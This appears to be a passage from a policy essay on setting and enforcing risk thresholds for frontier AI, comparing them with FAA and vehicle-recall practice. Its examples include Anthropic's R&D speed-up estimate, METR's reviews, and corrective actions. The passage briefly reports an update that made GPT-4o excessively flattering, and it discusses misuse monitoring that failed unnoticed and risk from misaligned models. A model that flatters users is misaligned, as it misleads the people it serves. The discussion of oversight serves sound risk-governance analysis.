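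Full agreement may also be unnecessary. Many industries set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which no further reduction is required. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. People who disagree about the lower limit may still agree on the upper one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses the upper limit.

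Any limit on added risk also needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use inconsistent ones. Suppose each release may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, compared with models already on the market. Ten releases could add a full percentage point without any of them exceeding the limit. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one for biological and chemical weapons, measuring how much its models help novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

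### An estimate of 1.97 against a line at two

A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But if the estimate is uncertain, comparing it with a limit can give a false impression of precision.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows the problem, although it concerns the pace of progress and not the probability of harm. In its public report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up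 of 1.97.

In its own main analysis, METR later estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about task difficulty ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The true speed-up could therefore easily have been above or below the threshold.

Describing risk in words doesn't avoid the problem. The Next Web noted that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the August report. A reader cannot tell from those words how high the risk is, or whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

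It is better to compare the whole range with the limit, as the National Academies advised for TARAM. In the invented example of 1,500 unauthorized actions, the first forecast (0.0015 to 1.5 serious outcomes a year) would not show whether the risk was above or below a limit of 0.01. The narrower forecast after the staged tests (0.011 to 0.42) is entirely above that limit, so the developer would know it had to act. Even before those tests, the developer could use the limit to judge how much more precise the estimate needed to be.

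### Inputs tuned to pass

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. If a company lowers each probability in a five-step chain by 30%, the overall estimate is about six times too low (0.7⁵ = 0.17), though no single figure looks unreasonable.

The choice of experts can have the same effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. A company could get a low estimate by inviting only machine learning specialists who have never worked on safety, and a campaigner could get a high one by inviting only safety researchers.

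Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or give each step of a chain to a different assessor who doesn't see the total. Splitting the chain makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total, but it doesn't help if the company picks optimistic assessors for every step.

Test results are harder to bias than opinions, but a company can still choose the test conditions. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks that does not use risk estimates. A model would trigger extra safeguards if it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network even once, using a fixed amount of computing. Without fixed conditions, a developer could avoid the safeguards by running only a few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance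 of failing all 50.

The proposal also does not prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, although the researchers intended it to. They require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, but by the method they specify, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a bound of about 0.3%. A false alarm of this kind is less dangerous than a missed one.

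### A guideline with recorded reasons

The FAA's guidelines inform decisions but don't dictate them, and a manager who accepts a risk above a guideline must sign a memo. Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board of directors or a regulator, which could have a veto.

This deals fairly well with false precision, because it doesn't require treating 1.97 and 2.03 as different results. The FAA also sends a case to its review board once the risk passes two-thirds of a guideline. Two-thirds of a factor of two is 1.33, so Anthropic's estimate would have gone to a review board whichever side of two it fell on.

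It does less to stop companies from tuning their estimates, because a company that gets its estimate low enough still avoids the review and the signature. Boeing's prediction that a broken MD-11 bearing would not make the lugs fail had that effect, probably without any intent to mislead. The FAA also writes its memo as a regulator judging someone else's product, whereas an AI developer that records its reasons for accepting a risk is explaining the decision to itself, unless an outsider with access to the evidence checks it.

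### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The August report received two reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of this review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

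The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on far more access. Between August and October, the reviewers received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

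The outside check was useful because it revealed that the company had been less certain in private than in public. It was also slow, since METR published 113 days after the July 15 cutoff for the models in the report. Readers also cannot check METR's work. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

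That reason may be genuine, but a regulator could review the same evidence confidentially, as the FAA does with manufacturers' data. METR has no power to demand access or to stop a release, and each review depended on terms that Anthropic accepted.

### Who would set and enforce a limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, because the public bears the risk. But developers know most about what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. A regulator would need both kinds of information to set a sensible limit. If it relied on the developer's estimates, the limit would reflect the developer's optimism.

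Existing law is only a partial solution. California penalizes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no institution can enforce a minimum standard across all companies. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework. The European Commission has more power under the AI Act. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it has no numerical limit for deciding when to do so.

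AI regulation may not need numerical risk limits. US vehicle-defect law already leads to fixes for driverless cars without them. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a "significant number of failures" is enough to show a defect. What counts as significant depends on the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts and the part's importance to safe driving. Two years later, the same court found an unreasonable risk in steering parts on old Cadillacs, although they usually failed at low speed.

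Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Once a company decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to tell the agency, and it must repair the vehicles free of charge.

Waymo filed its first recall after two of its driverless cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023, because the software misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later, finished in January, and filed the recall in February for 444 vehicles. In 2026 it announced two recalls on the same day, and by November 30 it still had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

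Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would probably meet a total risk limit set at the human level. Vehicle defect law still applies to them, because its test is whether a particular fault is unreasonably dangerous. A regulator of AI systems could start the same way by ordering fixes for specific faults while debate over a total limit continues. This approach works best when a fault is visible and has a clear cause, and it gives a regulator little to act on if the danger is a capability that nobody has yet misused.

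### Corrective actions and their speed

A limit also has to account for how long a dangerous system will stay in use after someone finds the problem. The FAA's control programs allow time for repair because operators have to get parts and bring airplanes in. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change every copy much faster.

Withdrawing a model is the quickest complete fix. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update within days. Users who depend on a withdrawn model lose it, and some may move to a competitor's model with the same fault.

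Restricting access keeps the model available to people the developer trusts. OpenAI started a program of this kind for GPT-5.5. To meet the 1.5% target of Anterola and colleagues, a developer might use identity checks that let through three attackers in 100 and monitoring that misses half of what those attackers do (0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015). The researchers found no evidence that any existing program performs this well.

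Added monitoring disrupts users least, but it can fail unnoticed. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer that relies on monitoring has to check regularly that it is running, as FAA engineers check service data after a repair.

None of these actions works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can copy them, retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't reach the copies. Suppose a model has a constant daily risk, and the limit is 0.01 expected serious outcomes over the whole exposure period. If a developer would need 100 days to notice a problem and one more to shut off a hosted model, the daily risk could be as high as 0.0001. If the weights are public and people use them for three years, the daily risk has to be about 11 times lower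 to meet the same limit. Developers would also have to show that the risk is this low before release, when they have no record of events from real use.
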